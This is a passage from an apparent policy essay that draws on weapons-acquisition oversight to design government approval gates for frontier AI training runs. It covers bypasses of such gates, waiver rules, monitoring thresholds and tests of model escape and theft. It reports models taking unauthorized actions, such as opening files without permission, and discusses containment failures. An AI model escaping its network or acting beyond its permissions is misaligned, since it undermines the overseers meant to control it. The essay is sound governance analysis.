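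A short delay may hurt developers less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its postponement. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but the announcement didn't cause the share price to collapse.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

When Sentinel's estimated cost rose by $63 billion, the Defense Department could cover the increase by taking money from other programs or asking Congress for more. If someone steals a dangerous model, however, the developer can't reliably get every copy back. OpenAI's framework prioritizes "instantaneous or irremediable" harms, and OpenAI warns in its November essay that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

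A gate can allow fewer mistakes when a bad approval could cause harm that people can't contain. Suppose an official approves four training runs a year and is wrong about the safety of one in 50. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad approval in ten years is about 55 percent. That error rate would be excellent for weapons acquisition, where a bad approval would cost money and the department could learn from it. For AI, it would be acceptable only if people could contain the harm from most bad approvals.

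So far, companies have been able to contain their failures. OpenAI stopped the September run and rebuilt its research network after the July incident, and neither event caused an irreversible disaster. The companies learned something from both. If the official at a gate had to treat every failure as a potential catastrophe, companies would lose the chance to learn from small ones, and the official might stop useful work for little benefit.

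Even so, the acquisition record is far too optimistic a guide to the worst cases. The Nunn-McCurdy Act can improve a program because officials can still restructure it after its costs have grown. After an irreversible AI failure, a new safety case might come too late to help. Higher stakes might make officials more cautious than the Pentagon's have been, but might also make the project seem too important to stop, as happened with Sentinel. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, and in the same essay he insists that authoritarian states must not build it first.

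## Designing an AI scaling gate against known bypasses

Several published proposals would require AI developers to get government approval before a large training run. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) considered licences for developing the most powerful models as well as for releasing them, partly because thieves could take a model before its release. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, told the US Senate that they supported licensing, according to *Certified Safe* (2024). *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) proposes a scheme in which developers would have to make a safety case before development began. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would first have companies notify the government of their largest runs and might later have regulators approve each one.

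These proposals mainly concern companies, but a government with an AGI project could also bypass its own gate. The acquisition record shows six ways to do this, and the table gives a rule against each.

| Bypass in weapons programs | Rule for the national laboratory | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An official of the service that wants the weapon decides | An official outside the project signs each approval in person | The ban on delegation comes from the old Milestone B law; using an outsider is an inference |
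| Conditions become factors to consider | The official may not approve a run that fails a listed condition | The old Milestone B law and Belfield |
| Officials waive requirements | Each waiver covers one run, expires, and appears in every budget document | The budget label comes from the old law; the expiry date is an inference |
| Production overtakes testing | The laboratory gets no chips or contract money for the next run before approval | Belfield proposes this for companies' chips; the rest is an inference from the F-35 |
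| Some programs are exempt | The gate covers any large run or wide use, whatever its label | Computing thresholds in AI rules, and a 2024 law on classified weapons |
| Secretaries certify nearly every program after a breach | Approval ends automatically if safety results get much worse than the original baseline | An inference from the Nunn-McCurdy record |

### Who signs

The Navy's acquisition chief usually decides whether a Navy missile may proceed, although the Navy wants the missile. To avoid this conflict of interest, the laboratory's approvals should come from an official who works for neither the laboratory nor its parent department. Similarly, in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for dropping the model but thinks a private company shouldn't decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

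The official should also have to personally sign the decision, as the U.S. Code required at Milestone B until December 2024, so that one identifiable person answers for it. But every large run would then have to wait if the official fell ill, and a government could block the project by leaving the post empty. The law would therefore need to name a stand-in, also from outside the project.

The director can fairly object that a distant official knows less about the model. Distance alone didn't work well at the Pentagon, where programs overran badly while the Under Secretary made most of the decisions. The official therefore needs independent testers, or will end up relying on the laboratory's own account. The official and the director would still answer to the same head of government, who could replace an official who kept refusing approval, though a fixed term would make that harder.

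As a further check, Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, with Washington making the decisions and its partners free to withdraw. A leader who wanted to take a big risk would have to keep most of the partners from leaving. Belfield compares this arrangement to the Joint Strike Fighter program. That program also shows the arrangement's drawback, which is that partners who are counting on the result can make a project harder to stop.

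### Conditions and waivers

A short list of conditions might require that

- outside testers have tried to get out of the closed network and failed
- a hired team has tried to steal the current model and failed
- the monitoring software catches at least 99 percent of planted violations
- staff can halt the run within five minutes.

The official could refuse a run that met all four conditions, but could not approve one that failed any of them. This matches Belfield's principle that a run should not go ahead unless regulators can be assured that the risks are low enough.

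The obvious objection is that nobody yet knows the right conditions. A model could meet all four and still be dangerous, while another run might be delayed for months because the monitors caught 98.8 percent of violations instead of 99. It would help to limit the conditions to facts that testers can establish and leave everything else to the safety case. The official should publish the required figures before the tests, so that nobody can lower them after seeing the results. Even with these measures, some useful runs will be delayed with little benefit.

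A strict list needs a way to make exceptions. The old Milestone B law required budget documents to flag waivers, but set no end date for them. A stricter law would limit each waiver to one run and a set period, and require it to identify the unmet condition and the reason the run can't wait. Suppose a run will take four months and the monitors catch 97 percent of violations, which is less than the condition requires. With a 60-day waiver, the laboratory could start the run but would have to stop it if the monitors weren't fixed within the 60 days. The model would still gain abilities under weaker monitoring during that time, so the law should not allow waivers for the conditions on theft and escape from the network.

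Labelling each waiver in the budget could show spies where the laboratory is weak. The current Milestone B section of the U.S. Code offers a partial solution. When a committee asks why an official approved a program, the answer must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The laboratory's public budget could likewise list a condition as unmet, with the details in a classified annex. The label also gives the official a reason to declare that a doubtful condition has been met, so the testers should send their results directly to the legislature.

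### No chips before approval

If the laboratory buys $10 billion of chips that will be useful for five years, each idle month wastes about $170 million. The director can quote that figure to the official at every review. The F-35 program had the same problem on a larger scale.

To prevent this, the legislature could put the money for each large run in a separate account, and the treasury would release it only after the official has signed. The U.S. Code already freezes major contracts in a similar way when a breach report is missing. Belfield would give companies access to large numbers of advanced chips only if they follow the safety rules.

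The main difficulty is how long a data center takes to build. If construction had to wait for the final safety case, the case would be out of date before the run could start. The government will therefore have to commit some money early, but it can reduce the resulting pressure to approve the run by having other work ready for the chips. In August 2026, many of OpenAI's Astra workloads remained paused until the company could move them to more secure environments, and it moved safety and alignment work first. The laboratory could likewise use the chips for safety and alignment work while it waits for approval.

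The official also needs evidence from smaller runs. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behavior and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The rule should allow such runs up to a combined limit, perhaps 5 percent of the computing planned for the full run, so that the laboratory can't assemble the full run from small pieces.

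### Every large run, whatever its name

A missile in the middle tier is exempt from Milestone B because of its legal category. An AI rule should instead be based on what the laboratory does. It should cover any training above a set amount of computing, and any use by more than a set number of people or with access to the internet, even if the work is labeled a prototype, a software update or a secret program. Congress moved in this direction when it ordered guidance extending the U.S. Code's critical-breach procedures to the largest classified weapons programs.

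In 2024, Belfield described 10<sup>26</sup> calculations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny of AI training. Governments chose computing as a stand-in for risk because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The total should include every round of training on the same model, to stop a laboratory from splitting a run to stay under the threshold. Auditors could compare that total with records of how busy the data center has been. Belfield also mentions a method in which auditors would send coded challenges to random chips, without seeing the work itself. A chip that answered late might be busy with an undeclared run.

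A computing threshold may soon be out of date. If a new method trains an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing, a dangerous run could fall below the limit. A second trigger based on test results would catch some of these models, but only once they existed. Writing on OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety rules based on capability (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

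Legislators also have to know that the runs exist. Belfield recounts that the US government hid part of the Manhattan Project's funding from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress. A state AGI project should give a list of every large run, waiver and exemption to a small committee of legislators with security clearances. This increases the risk of leaks, but without it only the people who want the project would know what it was doing.

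### When approval ends automatically

After a critical cost breach, the Secretary of Defense can let work continue for months and then certify a program the department wants. A stricter rule would end the approval as soon as a safety result passed a set limit, and work could resume only with the outside official's signature. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts works similarly.

Suppose the national laboratory's model takes unauthorized actions, such as opening files without permission, in 0.10 percent of test tasks when the project is first approved. Mint reported that OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly for this kind of failure. Later versions of the laboratory's model do worse, and the laboratory revises its baseline twice.

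| Test | Unauthorized actions | Above current baseline | Above original baseline | Under the Nunn-McCurdy thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | 0.10% | | | Baseline set at 0.10% |
| First review | 0.12% | 20% | 20% | Significant breach; baseline revised to 0.12% |
| Second review | 0.14% | 17% | 40% | Significant breach; baseline revised to 0.14% |
| Latest test | 0.16% | 14% | 60% | Critical breach |

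The latest result is a critical breach only because the law also counts growth over the original baseline. It is 14 percent above the revised baseline, which would not be a breach of any kind on its own.

#### A direct copy of the Nunn-McCurdy rule

If the result arrives on 1 March, the timetable that applied to the missile would require the head of the parent department to notify the legislature by 15 May and to end or certify the project by mid-October.

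The approval remains valid during this time because the U.S. Code does not require the Secretary to rescind it until after deciding to keep the program. A laboratory that produces a new model every three months could finish two more models before that decision.

The head of the department could easily adapt the five findings to safety by certifying that the project is essential to national security, that no safer alternative would do the job, that the project deserves its money more than other projects do, that the department's analysts consider the new figure reasonable, and that the managers can keep the rate under control. An honest official might sign all five. The analysts would have confirmed that the rate is 0.16 percent, but the findings would not require anyone to determine that this rate is safe.

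The head would then restructure the project and rescind its approval, but training under existing contracts could continue, as Sentinel's development did. If the department also adopted 0.16 percent as the new original baseline, the next critical breach would come at 0.20 percent, twice the rate at the first approval.

#### The stricter design

In the stricter design, outsiders run the tests and only the original baseline counts. The limit is still 50 percent above that baseline, or 0.15 percent of tasks, and the official can't waive it.

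| Date | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Outside testers | They send the result to the laboratory, the official and the legislature, and the approval ends |
| 1 March | Laboratory director | The director saves the model in training, stops the run, and returns users to the last version within the limit |
| 15 March | Outside testers | They repeat the test with new tasks; the official may restore the approval if the rate is below 0.15% |
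| 1 May | Laboratory director | If the second test confirms the problem, the director submits a new safety case with a corrected model, which the testers measure at 0.11% |
| By 1 June | Outside official | The official accepts or rejects the safety case in writing; without a signature, the run stays stopped |

The run stops for up to three months, whereas under the copied rule it might never stop. If the director could not get the rate below 0.15 percent, the official could not approve the run, and the director would have to ask the legislature to change the limit. A tighter limit of 25 percent would have stopped the project earlier, when the rate reached 0.14 percent.

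#### How many tests the limit needs

An automatic limit will sometimes stop a project even though its model has not become worse. In a test of 10,000 tasks, a limit of 0.15 percent is reached at 15 unauthorized actions. If the model's true rate were still 0.10 percent, chance would produce 15 or more in about 8 percent of tests. If the true rate had risen to 0.16 percent, the model would still stay under the limit in about 37 percent of tests. With 100,000 tasks, false alarms would almost disappear, but the worse model would still pass about one test in five.

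The rate also depends on the tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that models that work for longer have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The laboratory's newer model might therefore score worse because its tasks are longer, which could give the director an honest reason to revise the baseline. Testers can check by giving the original model the same tasks. If it also scores 0.16 percent, the newer model is no worse at the same work, although longer tasks may still be riskier with either model.

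### Rivals, emergencies and exempt channels

A laboratory could lose its lead over a rival during a three-month stop, but hurrying doesn't help if the rival can steal the result. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had security likely to keep out criminal gangs, let alone foreign intelligence services. He also argues that a joint project with most of the world's advanced chips would have a large enough lead to spend time on safety.

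These replies don't cover every case. If a rival is about to overtake the laboratory and the only problem is a slightly weak monitor, a strict gate has a real downside. The legislature should decide in advance how much delay it will accept, because during a race the project's leaders will say the next run is essential.

Emergencies justify exceptions to the rules on using a model more than exceptions to the rules on training one. During a cyberattack, a government might need to give an existing model to thousands of defenders that afternoon, but a training run that takes four months would rarely help. A law could let the head of government allow one specific use for 30 days, with notice to the legislature within two days and no renewal without a vote. The U.S. Code has a similarly narrow exception for new contract work on programs awaiting a new milestone approval.

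Strict rules also give people more reason to avoid them. If the gate took a year, the director might move the next run to a contractor or call it basic research. Covering every large run prevents the easiest evasions, and Belfield proposes halting runs that break the rules and possibly penalizing those responsible. But a government that wants to hide a run from its own auditors can probably do so for a while. Each added condition makes hiding a run more attractive, which is a good reason to keep the number of conditions small.

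### Many small reviews instead

A government could replace one large gate with many small reviews and release money only as the project shows results. GAO found that leading commercial companies work this way. Belfield's proposed joint AI project would train one model as a pilot and build a larger cluster of chips only if the pilot succeeded, with a new decision every one to two years. He borrows the idea from CERN, the European physics laboratory, which has built its particle accelerators one at a time, each larger and more expensive than the last.

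The national laboratory could move much faster than that. It could scale up to ten times the computing in four steps instead of one, multiplying the computing by about 1.8 each time. Testers would spend a week on the model after each step, and the official would release money for the next step if the results were good. The official could refuse with little loss, and would see how the model's abilities and failures changed along the way.

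OpenAI's experience supports this approach. The company gave some employees access to a long-running model and found failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring, then restored limited access. A single review before the model's first use would not have found those problems.

Small reviews have their own weaknesses. In the invented case, the rate of unauthorized actions rose by no more than 20 percent between reviews, so an official who compared each version only with the previous one might have approved them all. A dangerous ability could also appear within one small step, and people can learn from failures only if they can contain them. If "results" meant mainly greater capability, the funding would reward the director for speed.

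Frequent reviews could replace much of a large gate's paperwork if outsiders run the tests and compare the results with the original baseline. The official could let the director take the first three steps with one-week reviews and require a full safety case before the fourth, or earlier if the tests found a dangerous new ability.
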